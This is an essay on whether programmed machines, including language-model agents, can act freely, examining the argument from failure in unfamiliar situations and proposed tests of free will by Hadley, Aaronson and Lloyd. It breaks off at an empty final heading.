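# Whether machines can act freely, and what a fair test of agency requires

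## The claim that machines cannot act freely, and the terms needed to judge it

Free will is the capacity to choose among courses of action and to control which of them one takes. Many people think no programmed machine has it. One argument for this view, the argument from failure, is that a machine breaks down when it meets a situation nobody prepared it for, which supposedly shows that it was only ever running through its program.

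Suppose a warehouse robot carries shelves without trouble for months. Then staff move two rows of racks over a weekend, and the robot's stored map no longer matches the building. On Monday it stops at a rack where an aisle used to be and turns left and right until somebody resets it. Suppose also that a traveller gets off a train in a foreign city. She cannot read the signs, takes an exit that leads to another platform, and walks down the same corridor three times before she gives up and stands still. Both are in an unfamiliar situation, meaning one that differs in some stated respect from those a system was designed for, was trained on or has met. The layout is new to the robot, and the script and the building are new to the traveller. Hardly anyone would conclude that the traveller lacks free will because she got lost, so it is unclear why getting stuck should prove that the robot lacks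 it. There may be a good reason, such as the traveller's ability to ask for directions, but finding it requires carefully defined terms.

### Four questions that need separate answers

Someone who says a robot "isn't really choosing" might mean that it is not an agent, that it has no free will, that it is not conscious, or that nobody could fairly blame it. Even in ordinary cases that don't involve machines, some of these claims can be true while others are false.

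Agency is the capacity to act in pursuit of goals, guided by information about the situation. Computer scientists often use a weaker definition. The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, cites a textbook that describes artificial intelligence as the study of "agents that receive percepts from the environment and perform actions". The robot meets this definition because it has a camera and wheels. It is harder to tell whether the robot pursues a goal. Getting the shelf to the packing station is certainly the company's goal, but it takes evidence to show that it is the robot's goal too.

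Free will requires more than agency. A man who cannot stop washing his hands pursues a goal and uses information, since he finds the tap and notices when the soap runs out, yet most people would hesitate to call the washing free. List draws a similar line between a competent adult signing a contract and someone who is sleepwalking, drunk or acting from compulsion. On his account, free will requires agency, available alternatives and control by the agent's own intentions, and he applies these conditions to people, animals and machines.

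A system is conscious if it has experiences, meaning there is something it is like to be that system. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports an autumn 2020 survey of academic philosophers. Of the roughly 1,100 who answered a question about other minds, 88.6% accepted that some cats are conscious, 34.5% that some flies are, 3.4% that some AI systems of the day were, and 39.2% that some future AI systems will be. The survey predates modern chatbots, so its AI figures should carry little weight now. The figure for cats is more useful, because most of these philosophers think cats are conscious, yet courts do not hold cats legally responsible for what they do.

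Whether a free choice must be conscious is still disputed. The neuroscientist Benjamin Libet and colleagues found in 1983 that electrical activity in the motor area of the brain starts to rise before a person is aware of intending to move, and some readers took this as evidence against free will. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarizes the replies that arbitrary finger movements may be poor models of free action and that the early activity may be partly random fluctuation. The philosopher Neil Levy adds that consciousness may serve to bring information together, in which case it does no harm if a person becomes aware of a decision slightly late. So an objector who says that a robot does not choose because it feels nothing still needs to show that choosing requires consciousness.

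Moral responsibility has several senses, and most of this debate concerns a narrow one that Derk Pereboom calls basic desert. In this sense, an agent deserves blame or praise simply because it did something while understanding the act's moral status, whatever good or harm the blame or praise would do. *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that many philosophers define free will as the control this kind of responsibility requires. They usually add that responsibility also requires knowledge, so an agent can choose freely without deserving blame. A small child may well choose freely between a red cup and a blue one, yet may not understand enough to deserve blame for pouring juice into a laptop. If the warehouse robot runs over somebody's foot, the operator or manufacturer may have to pay even if the robot has no free will, and showing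 that the robot had free will would not be enough to show that it was to blame.

### Determinism and the main positions on free will

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* says, slightly more carefully, that given how things are at some time, natural law fixes how they go from then on. If determinism is true, it applies to the traveller as much as to the robot, and her third walk down the corridor was settled before railways existed.

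Incompatibilists think that nobody could have free will in such a world. Their best-known argument is the Consequence Argument, which Carl Ginet and Peter van Inwagen developed from the 1960s on and which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) sets out. Given determinism, what people do follows from the laws of nature together with events in the remote past. The laws are not up to anyone, and neither is what happened before they were born, so what people do today is not up to them either. A second incompatibilist argument concerns where an action comes from, rather than whether the person had alternatives. If conditions that existed long before the traveller's birth were enough to produce her walk, then she is at best one of its later causes and not its ultimate source.

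Compatibilists think that free will can exist even if determinism is true, but they disagree about which step of the arguments against their view to reject. Some deny that freedom requires the ability to do otherwise, while others accept that it does but think people in a deterministic world have that ability in the sense that matters. Hobbes and Hume gave an early version in which a person is free when she does what she wants and nothing stops her. In their view, saying that she could have done otherwise means that she would have if she had wanted to.

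That analysis fails, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) shows. Danielle is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father, who does not know this, offers her a blond puppy and a black one, and she happily takes the black one. She would have picked up the blond puppy if she had wanted to, but she could not have wanted to, so that alternative was not open to her. Later compatibilists have therefore looked for a better account of freedom than being able to do what one wants without obstruction. They often appeal to reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons and to act differently when the reasons are different.

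Incompatibilists also disagree about whether people have free will. Libertarians (the name has nothing to do with politics here) believe that people have it and that determinism is therefore false. Sceptics believe that people lack it. The older sceptics were hard determinists, who accepted determinism and concluded that people have no free will. Few people defend that position today, largely because the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics has put determinism in doubt. Most present-day sceptics think the physics makes no difference, because an agent controls neither a choice fixed by earlier causes nor one that comes down to chance. They deny responsibility in the sense of basic desert, but many of them still think it reasonable to ask a wrongdoer for her reasons, to expect an apology, and to restrain dangerous people.

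Bourget and Chalmers also asked philosophers about free will. Of the 1,758 who answered, 59.2% accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 18.8% libertarianism and 11.2% the view that there is no free will; the rest gave other answers. PhilPapers' results page for the question, *Free will*, also reports that compatibilism rose from 59.1% in 2009 to 62.8% in 2020 when the comparison is restricted to similar departments. Only 23% of the 7,685 philosophers in the target group completed the survey, most of those worked in the analytic tradition, and "lean towards" covers a good deal of hesitation. Still, a majority this large makes it hard to assume that everyone accepts the inference "its behaviour is determined, so it isn't free".

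People outside philosophy judge free will and responsibility differently depending on how the question is put. When Eddy Nahmias and colleagues described a supercomputer that could predict every human action without error, a large majority still said that a man who robbed a bank did so of his own free will. Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe asked in the abstract whether anyone in a deterministic universe could be morally responsible, and 86% said no, the incompatibilist answer. But when another group read about a man in that universe who burns down his house to kill his family, 72% held him responsible. Psychologists have not settled which judgement is mistaken. Even a strong intuition about the warehouse robot probably also depends on how the question is put.

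Compatibilism removes one reason for denying that the robot has free will, but the robot must still meet whatever conditions the compatibilist sets. If scepticism is correct, neither the robot nor the traveller has free will, so scepticism cannot set machines apart from people. Libertarianism could, provided that the libertarian can identify the right kind of openness in human choices and show that machines lack it.

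Randomness alone would not be the right kind. Alan Turing said in a 1951 broadcast that the behaviour of a programmed digital computer is "completely determined", and asked how such a machine could even appear to have free will. He suggested that it could be connected to a roulette wheel or a supply of radium. But he had written the year before that he would not describe a computer with a random element as having free will. He was probably right, as the philosopher Proudfoot explains, because such a machine could have behaved differently only in the sense that the wheel could have stopped at another number.

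### Three senses of "programmed"

Geoffrey Jefferson, who debated Turing on the radio in 1952, objected that a computer answers only the problems people give it, using a method its operator has arranged in advance. That was a fair description of the computers of his day. The word "programmed" now covers at least three different relations between a person and a machine, and Jefferson's objection about method fits only one of them well.

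In the oldest sense, a programmer writes the rules by hand. The warehouse robot might contain an instruction to wait thirty seconds when something blocks the aisle, then try the next aisle, then stop and signal for help. Somebody anticipated the blocked aisle and decided what the robot should do. Much of twentieth-century AI worked this way, through explicit operations on symbols, and one can in principle point to the line of code behind each response.

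A machine can also get its behaviour from training. Engineers choose an objective, such as shelves delivered per hour without a collision, and supply examples or a simulated warehouse to practise in. An algorithm then adjusts the numerical settings of a neural network, often many millions of them, to improve the score. Although people chose what counts as success, nobody chose how the machine responds to a particular blocked aisle. The engineers may be unable to say afterwards what rule the network follows, or whether it has anything worth calling a rule.

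People can also give a machine instructions while it is in use. A supervisor might type that the robot should serve the east side first today and keep out of aisle nine. The instruction changes what the machine does without changing its code or its trained settings, and tomorrow's instruction can reverse it. In this sense people routinely program one another. The traveller's hotel, for example, may have told her to take the north exit.

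The claim that a machine "only does what it was programmed to do" can therefore be close to true in the first sense but plainly false in the second, which requires that somebody foresaw and selected each action. In the third sense, the claim would also imply that no employee who follows a request acts freely.

### What a language-model agent is in 2026

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next fragment of text in a huge body of writing, and then train further to follow instructions and complete tasks. On its own it only produces text. A language-model agent is such a model joined to memory and tools to carry out tasks of many steps. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it the task, a record of what has happened so far and a list of the available tools. The model's output may include a request to search the web, run a program or change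 a file. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the record and runs the model again, and this loop continues until the task is finished or something stops it. In 2026 people use these agents to write and test software, operate websites and pursue research questions, sometimes for hours with little supervision. All three senses of "programmed" apply to them, because engineers wrote the harness, training shaped the model and the user typed the task. Many harnesses also choose each fragment of text partly at random. This is a modern form of the roulette wheel Turing discussed in 1951, and it gives the agent no more freedom than the wheel gave his machine. Calling these systems "agents" does not show that they have agency in a stricter sense, because the name comes from computer scientists' looser use of the word.

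### The order of work

Anyone judging the claim that machines cannot act freely should first ask whether machines' failures would support it, even if every report of them were accurate. If they would not, collecting more failures is a waste of time.

The next step is to choose a standard of free will before looking at how any machine performs. List's survey of the small literature on free will in AI shows how much the conclusion depends on that standard. Most earlier authors reached negative conclusions, in part because they set more demanding conditions than he does. Lenore and Manuel Blum, for example, define free will as the ability to violate physics, which the traveller cannot do either. Frank Martela, who starts from conditions close to List's, concludes that some agents built on language models have what he calls functional free will. Once the standard is chosen, one can settle whether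 a history of programming or training rules out freedom regardless of what the system can now do.

The judge next needs facts about behaviour, starting with a baseline of how people and animals cope in unfamiliar conditions, since the robot's failure means little without one. The comparison with machines has to be fair. If the traveller may ask a guard for directions, the robot needs some way of asking too. Even a fair comparison mostly measures success, and a system can succeed by luck or by rote, so the judge also has to test for goals and for control, for instance by making the delivery pointless and seeing whether the robot still tries to make it. Finally, the judge should give a verdict, naming the particular system, the standard applied, and which of the four questions the verdict answers.

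## What failure in an unfamiliar situation shows

The argument from failure is older than computers. In part V of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes imagined machines that looked and acted like people, and asked how anyone could tell the two apart. He expected the machines to do many things as well as people or better, but to fail completely at others. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quotes Descartes' explanation in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Descartes argued that reason is "a universal instrument" that serves in all sorts of situations, whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action. He thought nobody could in practice fit enough arrangements into one machine to cover everything that happens in a life.

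Descartes judged animals the same way. Many animals do certain things more skilfully than people, but he thought their lack of skill at everything else showed that they have no reason. He believed the arrangement of their organs produces their behaviour, much as wheels and springs let a clock keep better time than a person can.

Turing (1950) answered the common objections to thinking machines. Some critics granted that machines could do everything claimed for them so far, but insisted that no machine would ever do some particular thing, such as show initiative, learn from experience, do something really new, or enjoy strawberries and cream. Turing noticed that people usually gave no support for these claims, and he guessed that they were generalizing from the machines they had seen. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, each built for one narrow purpose and useless for a slightly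 different one, and concludes that all machines must be like that. He compared this to English children deciding that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He also thought that much of the narrowness came from small memories. Until shortly before he wrote, machines that could store even a thousand digits were very rare.

Turing also dealt with a harder objection, from mathematical logic. For any digital computer, even one with unlimited memory, there are yes-or-no questions that it will either answer wrongly or never answer. Turing replied that nobody had proved the human intellect free of such limits, and that people are wrong too often themselves to take much pleasure in a machine's mistake. He added that a question one machine cannot answer correctly may be easy for another. His response is an early version of the parity reply, the argument that failure in unfamiliar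 situations cannot by itself show a lack of free will, because humans and animals fail in them too.

Dreyfus thought that Descartes had given the wrong reason. Descartes' argument is plausible only if a machine has relatively few possible states, but a modern computer has so many that it could in principle respond to a seemingly endless variety of situations. Dreyfus based his own objection on the AI programs of 1957 to 1967, which often did well in a small, tidy domain but then failed to generalise. For example, engineers had some early success with equipment that split speech into separate sounds. But listeners hear the same sound wave as different speech sounds depending on the meaning they expect, and nobody knew how to build that expectation into a machine. Dreyfus argued that writing rules for restricted contexts did not solve the real problem, because intelligent behaviour relies on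 background knowledge that nobody had formalised. Rules for using that knowledge would need further rules for applying them, without end. He suspected that people avoid this regress because they have bodies and are already engaged in practical activity.

Dreyfus also thought further progress on machines that take dictation was unlikely. He was wrong, and people now routinely dictate messages to their phones. He was generalising from about ten years of programs, the kind of induction Turing had warned against. His criticism of hand-written rules has held up better, since dictation became reliable mainly through training on recorded speech.

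Descartes wanted to show that people have an immaterial soul, Turing was discussing whether machines can think, and Dreyfus whether digital computers can be intelligent. None of them was mainly arguing about free will. Turing remarked in 1947 that "acting like a machine" had come to mean a lack of adaptability, and Proudfoot suggests that this may also make a machine with free will sound like a contradiction. But this association between words doesn't prove that machines lack free will, and any conclusion about freedom needs a further premise connecting it with adaptability.

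### The argument step by step

With that premise added, the argument has three steps.

1. Anything with free will can cope with unfamiliar situations.
2. No programmed machine can cope with unfamiliar situations.
3. Therefore, no programmed machine has free will.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is unclear in both premises how many unfamiliar situations are meant. If free will requires coping with all of them, machines lack it, but so do the lost traveller and everyone else who has ever faced a problem they could not solve. If it requires coping with only some, people can have it, but certain machines also meet the requirement. A chess program regularly faces positions that have never occurred in any earlier game, and it usually finds a good move. Even a warehouse robot meets the requirement if it can steer around a pallet left in an aisle for the first time.

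An objector could set the threshold somewhere in between, for example at the number of unfamiliar situations an ordinary adult can handle. That avoids the dilemma, but the objector then has to explain why freedom begins there. A four-year-old can handle far fewer unfamiliar situations than an adult, yet most people think the child makes some free choices. The second premise also becomes a claim about how particular machines perform in a particular year, so it can no longer rule out freedom for machines in general.

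Descartes' own version is better than this, because he knew that people make mistakes. A fair reading is that reason lets a person make a sensible attempt in any kind of situation, whether or not the attempt succeeds. The traveller and the robot do differ in this way, since the traveller could draw a picture of a street and show it to a guard, while the robot can only turn left and right. But people who panic in a smoke-filled corridor may not make a sensible attempt either, and a language-model agent can often make one at a task its developers never thought of. So this version counts against only some machines.

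Another problem with the first premise is that failing at a task is different from failing to choose. Someone who loses a game of chess still chose all her moves. The traveller may compare two exits, take the left one for a good reason, and still end up on the wrong platform. A failure is evidence about free will only if it reveals something about the choosing, such as that the system had no alternatives or that nothing it detected could have changed its behaviour. This objection seems to me more serious than the parity reply, because it would still apply if people never failed at anything.

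### Three meanings of "unfamiliar"

People use "unfamiliar" for situations that differ in important ways. The situation may be unlike anything in the system's past experience, or the designer may not have foreseen it. People also often call a situation unfamiliar when it lacks the information or tools the task requires, even if everything else about it is well known.

A situation can be new to a robot even though its designers foresaw it. For example, engineers may have tested other warehouse robots on rearranged racks, while this one has only ever worked in one layout. A robot can also have experience with something nobody foresaw, such as a pillar that is missing from the engineers' plans but that it has driven around for months. And if its camera breaks, it may fail in an aisle that it has crossed ten thousand times.

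People and machines are hard to compare in situations their designers did not foresee, because people have no designer whose plans anyone can check. Machines also sometimes succeed in such situations. Turing agreed that nobody can write rules of conduct for every eventuality, such as a traffic light that shows red and green together. A driver may decide that it is safest to stop, but stopping may cause some other difficulty later. Engineers cannot foresee every eventuality either, so any machine that works outside a tightly controlled setting will encounter cases they did not consider. It may still handle many of them. This is especially clear with trained machines, since nobody chose their responses case by case.

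Failures that come from missing information or tools are the easiest to misread. The robot had the wrong map, and the traveller could not read the signs. If the robot would have managed with the right map and the traveller with a phrasebook, their failures show very little about their abilities.

### The pianist without a piano

A trained pianist at a bus stop cannot play a sonata, because there is no piano. In another sense she still can, because she has not lost her training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) makes the same point with a tennis player who has no racquet. The skill the pianist keeps is a general ability. She has the specific ability to play only when she is in a position to use that skill, for instance when she is sitting at a piano with nothing to stop her. An observer who concluded at the bus stop that she had never learned to play would be mistaking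 the lack of a specific ability for the lack of a general one.

The obstacle can also be in her own body. Clarke's *Free Will and Abilities to Act* discusses Kadri Vihvelin's example of a pianist whose fingers are broken or who is unconscious during surgery. She has not forgotten how to play, but putting a piano in the room would not help. Similarly, the robot might stop because its battery is flat, its map is wrong, or its software cannot plan a new route under any conditions. Only the last would show that it lacks the general ability to find its way around a changed warehouse.

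General abilities also differ in the range of conditions in which an agent can exercise them, and the philosopher Simon Kittle calls an ability local if that range is narrow. A tennis player who can serve only on a well-kept court with almost no wind still has the ability to serve, and a robot that can deliver shelves in only one layout may likewise have a very local ability. Abilities can be more or less local, which helps explain why it is so hard to say where coping begins.

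The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "ability" in a sense that applies only to agents, so calling the robot's navigation an ability would assume that the robot is an agent. The objector can reasonably reject that assumption. But the distinction between lacking a skill and lacking an opportunity doesn't depend on the word "ability". A printer that can print only in black differs in this way from a colour printer that has run out of ink, whether or not either one is an agent.

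To show that the robot lacks a general capacity, an objector should therefore charge the battery, correct the map, and test whether the robot still fails across a range of layouts.

### Three attempts to repair the argument

Someone who accepts the parity reply might still think machine failures are special. Machines may fail more often than people, fail differently, or fail because of their program.

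Suppose unfree agents do fail more often than free ones. As an invented example, free agents fail a certain unfamiliar task 60% of the time, and unfree agents fail it 80% of the time. Before the test, an observer thinks the robot is equally likely to be free or unfree. If 100 free agents and 100 unfree agents attempted the task, 60 of the free agents and 80 of the unfree ones would fail. Of the 140 agents that failed, about 43% would be free. So if the robot fails, the observer should lower the probability that it is free from 50% to about 43%.

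A success would be stronger evidence than a failure. Forty free agents and twenty unfree agents succeed, so a robot that succeeds would have about a 67% probability of being free. If failures are independent, five in a row would lower the probability of freedom to about 19%, while seven failures and three successes would leave it at about 52%, slightly above where it started. But if the robot gets stuck five times at the same rack because of the same wrong map, the observer has learned little more than from the first time.

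The strength of the evidence from a failure depends on the ratio between the two failure rates. If free and unfree agents both failed 80% of the time, a failure would not be evidence either way. A more basic problem is that nobody knows how to get the real rates. Researchers can measure how often people and certain machines fail, but to use those figures as the failure rates of free and unfree agents, they would have to assume that the people are free and the machines are not, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

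A more promising claim is that machines fail differently from people. On this view, a person who gets stuck will notice and try something else, while a machine will repeat itself, not notice that anything is wrong, and learn nothing. Unlike a count of failures, this difference seems relevant to free will, because if a system keeps doing the same thing whatever happens, we have reason to doubt that information about the situation controls what it does.

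However, the difference is less clear than it sounds. The traveller walked down the same corridor three times, and people at a jammed printer often press the print button again and again. The usual example of mechanical repetition in animals is a digger wasp. It supposedly repeats one step of its routine for ever when an experimenter interferes, but Keijzer (2013) found in *The Sphex story* that endless repetition is not the standard result. Machines also differ in how they respond to failure. An engineer can give the robot a counter, so that it marks the aisle as blocked after two failed attempts and plans another route. A language-model agent can use the record of a failed attempt to try a different method, even if its trained settings stay the same.

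Lasting learning and control at the moment of choice are different capacities, and a system may have either without the other. A man with severe amnesia may not remember today's mistakes tomorrow, but hardly anyone would say that he cannot choose between soup and a sandwich at lunch. So the objector would do best to ask whether a particular system can detect that its action isn't working and change course because of it. That is a good question about a robot or a person, but the answer won't be the same for every machine.

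The last way to repair the objection is to say that a machine's failure is special because its program causes it. Turing distinguished errors of functioning, in which a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from how it was designed to, from errors of conclusion, in which the machine produces a false answer. The objector presumably means that the robot got stuck because it did exactly what its program required, not because it had a mechanical or electrical fault.

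People's failures can have a similar explanation. A visitor who learned to cross roads in France may look the wrong way in London because of a habit that has kept her safe for thirty years. Her training explains the mistake, but it would be odd to conclude that she had no free will when she stepped off the kerb. A program may differ from a habit, but an objection based on that difference doesn't depend on the robot's failure. If the robot had found its way through the new layout, the objector would say that it succeeded because of its program, and would still deny that it was free. Like Ada Lovelace's claim that a machine only does what people know how to order it to do, this objection is about where behaviour comes from, and it needs its own argument.

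### The limits of the parity reply

The parity reply removes one argument against free will in machines, but it gives no reason to think that any machine has free will. A vending machine rejects a torn banknote, and a new cashier may not know what to do with one either, but this doesn't show that the machine chose anything. The parity reply also answers only the argument from failure, and the objector may have other reasons for treating machines and people differently.

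Coping very well with an unfamiliar situation would not be enough to show that a machine acts freely, either. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll a six in a thin sense, but the philosopher Alfred Mele points out that another sense of ability requires some control. Clarke argues that even having the skills and opportunities to do something else does not settle whether it is up to a person which of her abilities she exercises. He is discussing people in a deterministic world, but the same question would remain open for a robot that could find its way through any warehouse.

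A sceptic about free will can also use the parity reply against people. If the robot's failures show that it is a mere mechanism, and people fail in the same ways, then perhaps people are mere mechanisms too. As Proudfoot notes, Turing allowed in 1951 that the feeling of free will might be an illusion, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett has described the fear that people are like the digger wasp, only less obviously so. Replying that people fail too doesn't block this conclusion, because it supports only giving people and machines the same verdict. To block it, one has to deny that freedom requires coping with unfamiliar situations. That answers the sceptic who argues from failure, but most sceptics argue from earlier causes and chance, and their arguments would apply equally to a person who never failed in this way.

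## Rules for a test that does not assume its answer

Failure in unfamiliar situations cannot settle whether a machine is free, so people on both sides are tempted to settle it by definition. For example, someone might argue that only living things choose, and that the warehouse robot does not choose because it is not alive. The conclusion follows, but the argument begs the question, meaning that only someone who already accepted the conclusion would accept the premise. Anyone who thinks the robot might choose already thinks something lifeless might choose.

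Arguments for machine agency can also assume their answer. Someone who concludes that a robot chose the left-hand aisle because the staff say it did is assuming that whatever we describe as choosing does choose. Nobody who doubts that the robot chose will accept that assumption, since people also say that water chooses the easiest way downhill.

Philosophers have defended more careful versions of both views. Alva Noë, in *Rage against the machine*, writes that computers "don't actually do anything" and don't even compute. That claim alone won't persuade anyone who thinks a chess program plays chess. But Noë also argues that to think is to resist, and that no machine resists. This argument is more useful because an examiner can look for resistance in a machine, as long as the definition of resistance doesn't limit it to living things.

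Daniel Dennett counted as an agent anything whose behaviour people can usefully and extensively predict by crediting it with beliefs and desires. This is much stricter than going by how people talk, but List worries that it still makes agency depend on the observer. He treats successful predictions of this kind as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in, just as a driving licence is good evidence that someone can drive but is not the ability itself.

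Technical names can mislead too. The mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen called one of their results the free will theorem. Roughly, if two experimenters are free to choose how they measure a pair of particles, and no signal travels faster than light, then nothing fixes the particles' responses in advance. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson prefers the name "freshly-generated randomness theorem", because dice-throwing machines could replace the experimenters without affecting the result.

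### Six rules and the reasons for them

An examiner who wants to avoid both mistakes can follow six rules.

1. Describe a capacity, not a material or a maker.
2. Check that a competent adult passes.
3. Check that a thermostat and a sleepwalker fail.
4. Fix the pass mark beforehand, and make sure that either result is possible.
5. Hold every candidate to the same standard of evidence.
6. Never award a pass for imitation alone.

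People who disagree about whether a robot is an agent could still agree on how to test whether it can change course when the reasons change. Requiring an agent to consist of living cells or to have no designer would rule the robot out before anyone had observed its behavior.

We use the adult, the thermostat and the sleepwalker to check the test itself, as a laboratory tries out a pregnancy test on people whose condition it already knows. The adult should be awake, sober and under no compulsion. The thermostat switches the heating on when the room gets too cold. As List notes, a mechanical description of the thermostat is simpler than saying that it "believes" the room is cold and "chooses" to warm it, and explains its behaviour just as well.

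The sleepwalker is the most instructive of the three because she has the same body, brain and upbringing asleep as awake. Any test based on material or origin must therefore give the same result for both states, and it will be wrong about one of them. This is a good reason to test for a capacity instead, even when no machines are involved. The sleepwalker also keeps most of her general abilities while asleep, so the examiner has to find out whether the candidate could use the capacity at the time of the action.

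The pass mark should be fixed before the test because people move it once they see the results. An objector who attributes every success to the program isn't testing anything, and neither is an enthusiast who calls it a choice whether the robot obeys or not. They could agree beforehand that the robot passes if it abandons a blocked route in at least eight of ten new layouts. Eight is somewhat arbitrary, but it would be chosen before anyone saw the score.

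A thought experiment by the physicist Mark Hadley, in *A deterministic model of the free will phenomenon*, shows why every candidate should face the same standard. A rocket lands and a figure in a spacesuit climbs out. It might be an agent as free as we are, or an automaton programmed by an advanced alien race. It may walk about, set up experiments and learn our language. It may also say that it has free will when asked, but a programmer could easily have supplied that answer. Hadley thinks that any proposed test should determine whether this visitor has free will, and that people must pass it too. Without such a test, he says, it is little more than prejudice to declare that the automaton at a fairground lacks free will while the pickpocket there has it. The visitor is a useful case because nobody knows what is inside the suit or where it came from, so the examiner has to say what other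 evidence would count.

### Why unpredictability is a bad test

Some writers on AI have linked free will to unpredictability, and a machine that always does what its engineers expect does seem less free than one that surprises them. Hadley tests this idea on a fairground automaton. When a visitor inserts a coin, the automaton pours a cup of tea, perhaps adds milk and sugar, then drinks it or leaves it on the table.

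The simplest version drinks at every coin. A slightly more complicated one drinks at every other coin, a pattern a visitor would soon notice. Hadley then hides the mechanism in a box with a lever. The automaton drinks when the lever is up and leaves the cup when the lever is down. One wheel flips the lever at every coin, and a slower wheel flips it again at every seventh. If the lever starts down, the automaton drinks at the first, third and fifth coins, leaves the cup at the second, fourth, sixth and seventh, then repeats the series. Hadley exaggerates in saying that predictability has practically vanished by this point, since a patient visitor could find the pattern with a few dozen coins. But ten cogs with ten gear ratios each would give the box ten billion internal states, and a cog that moved the lever only once in 999,983 turns would make the automaton look almost spontaneous. An engineer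 who knew the design and the position of every cog could still predict whether it would drink at each coin.

Hadley next adds randomness. The automaton could follow a table of random numbers, cut into a wheel as present and missing teeth, or read a very fast clock when the coin drops and drink if the count is even. Finally, he replaces the clock with a quantum process, which physicists think is random in a deeper sense. All of these versions look alike from outside the box. If someone recorded the quantum results and cut them into a gear wheel, a second automaton would make the same series of decisions by clockwork.

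Hadley concludes that no conceivable test of an agent's decisions could show whether they are deterministic. Some experiments can distinguish quantum randomness from anything classical, but they use widely separated pairs of entangled particles, usually in high vacuum and at very low temperatures, and he sees no evidence that anything similar contributes to human decisions. The gear wheel example is less convincing when the examiner can ask questions, because the clockwork copy would need an answer ready for whatever the examiner says next. But a test of limited length allows only finitely many questions, so a large enough store of answers could in principle cover them all. I think Hadley is right about behaviour, and his point applies to people as well, since no record of the traveller's choices, however long, could show that they were undetermined.

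A test of unpredictability also misclassifies easy cases. The ten-cog automaton would pass, and so would a Geiger counter, which clicks at random when radioactive material is near. Some people would fail while choosing freely. List's friends can predict that he will order a soft drink because he dislikes alcohol, but he still decides. The result also depends on the observer, since the engineer can predict the automaton's behavior and the visitor can't. And people aren't very good at being unpredictable. Aaronson wrote a simple program that invited users to press the G and H keys in any order and guessed the next key from earlier patterns. It was regularly right about 70% of the time, whereas it would have been right about 50% of the time if users had chosen each key by flipping a coin.

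Aaronson nevertheless defends a more demanding version. He grants that free will is not the same as unpredictability, but he tends to think it requires what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can assign reliable probabilities. A radioactive atom doesn't qualify, because physicists know its probabilities very well. So that the test doesn't depend on who is watching, he considers the best prediction any outside observer could make using any physically possible technology that doesn't destroy the system. The tea-drinking automaton would fail, since someone could open the box. List's soft drinks example wouldn't count against Aaronson's view, because he accepts that human choices are partly predictable and points out that advertisers rely on this.

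This is a serious hypothesis about physics, but no one can use it as a test yet. Aaronson himself considers it an open question whether human brains are unpredictable in this sense, so an examiner could not check that a competent adult passes.

### Two better attempts

Hadley's own test is to challenge the candidate to do something rare that has no apparent value to it, or may even harm it, and see whether the challenge changes its behaviour. A right-handed person who has signed her name a thousand times with her right hand can use her left if somebody says she can't. The alien might walk up to a fire if challenged. Hadley describes a deterministic program that would pass. It decides whether to take a second biscuit by weighing goals such as satisfying its hunger, not looking greedy, and independence, which it satisfies by meeting challenges. When someone asks whether it had to take the biscuit,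 the question counts as a challenge, so the balance of goals shifts and the program leaves the next biscuit on the tray.

Challenging the candidate is a better test than looking for unpredictability, because the candidate has to respond to something. A thermostat would fail, and presumably a sleepwalker would too. But the examiner cannot easily distinguish meeting a challenge from following an order. If a supervisor types "drive into the wall" and the robot does it, that looks more like obedience than independence. The test could also fail someone who acts freely, since a sensible person may freely refuse to put her hand near a flame. Hadley predicts that audiences will credit a cartoon character with free will if it responds to challenges. They may well do so, but what convinces observers can be a poor guide to whether something has a will. Hadley also suggests that people came to credit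 the weather with a will in the same way, after they prayed for a storm to end and saw it end.

Seth Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, proposes a test that candidates give themselves. It has four questions.

1. Am I a decider, that is, something that takes in information, processes it and issues a decision?
2. Do I decide by recursive reasoning, meaning any process that a computer could in principle simulate?
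3. Can I model and simulate, at least partly, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

The passing answers are yes, yes, yes and no. Answering yes to all four questions does not show an especially high degree of freedom. Lloyd has a proof that a decider for which the first three answers are true cannot predict all its own decisions, so he says that anyone who also answers yes to the fourth is lying. The answer could also be an honest mistake.

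In one version of the proof, every decider must answer 1 for yes or 0 for no within a time limit, and silence counts as no. Each decider has a number, and f(d, k) is decider d's answer to problem k. If some general method could work out all these answers within the same time limit, someone could use it to build a decider that answers every problem k with the opposite of decider k's answer, 1 − f(k, k). Let g be this new decider's number. Its answer to problem g is f(g, g) by the definition of f, but 1 − f(g, g) by construction. These can't be equal when the answer must be 0 or 1, so there is no such method. Any general method of predicting decisions must therefore sometimes take longer than the decisions themselves. If there is no time limit, a similar argument shows that no method works in every case.

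Lloyd thinks this explains why people feel free even if their decisions are determined, because they usually cannot know what they will decide until they have worked through the decision. But the proof doesn't imply that any particular decision is hard to predict. Lloyd used to study the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe at length, convinced that he might choose anything, and then always order the same half plate of chile rellenos. His wife knew all along what he would order. Aaronson adds that the proof doesn't rule out one person predicting another's decisions, given slightly more computing power. The predictor could seal the prediction in an envelope for the other person to open after deciding. That person would probably find this more disturbing than being able to predict their own decisions.

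Even a pass shows only that the candidate is likely to believe that it has free will. A thermostat fails because it has just two internal states and cannot model itself. Lloyd thinks a phone's operating system seems to pass, since it allocates memory and processing time to itself as well as to the apps. The man who can't stop washing his hands would presumably pass too, because none of the questions is about compulsion. Lloyd also admits that someone could wire a very simple automaton to answer yes, yes, yes, no to any four questions. He doesn't mind, because the test is for the candidate's own benefit and a cheat fools only itself. But someone judging the robot from outside cannot rely on it to answer honestly.

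### The gaming problem

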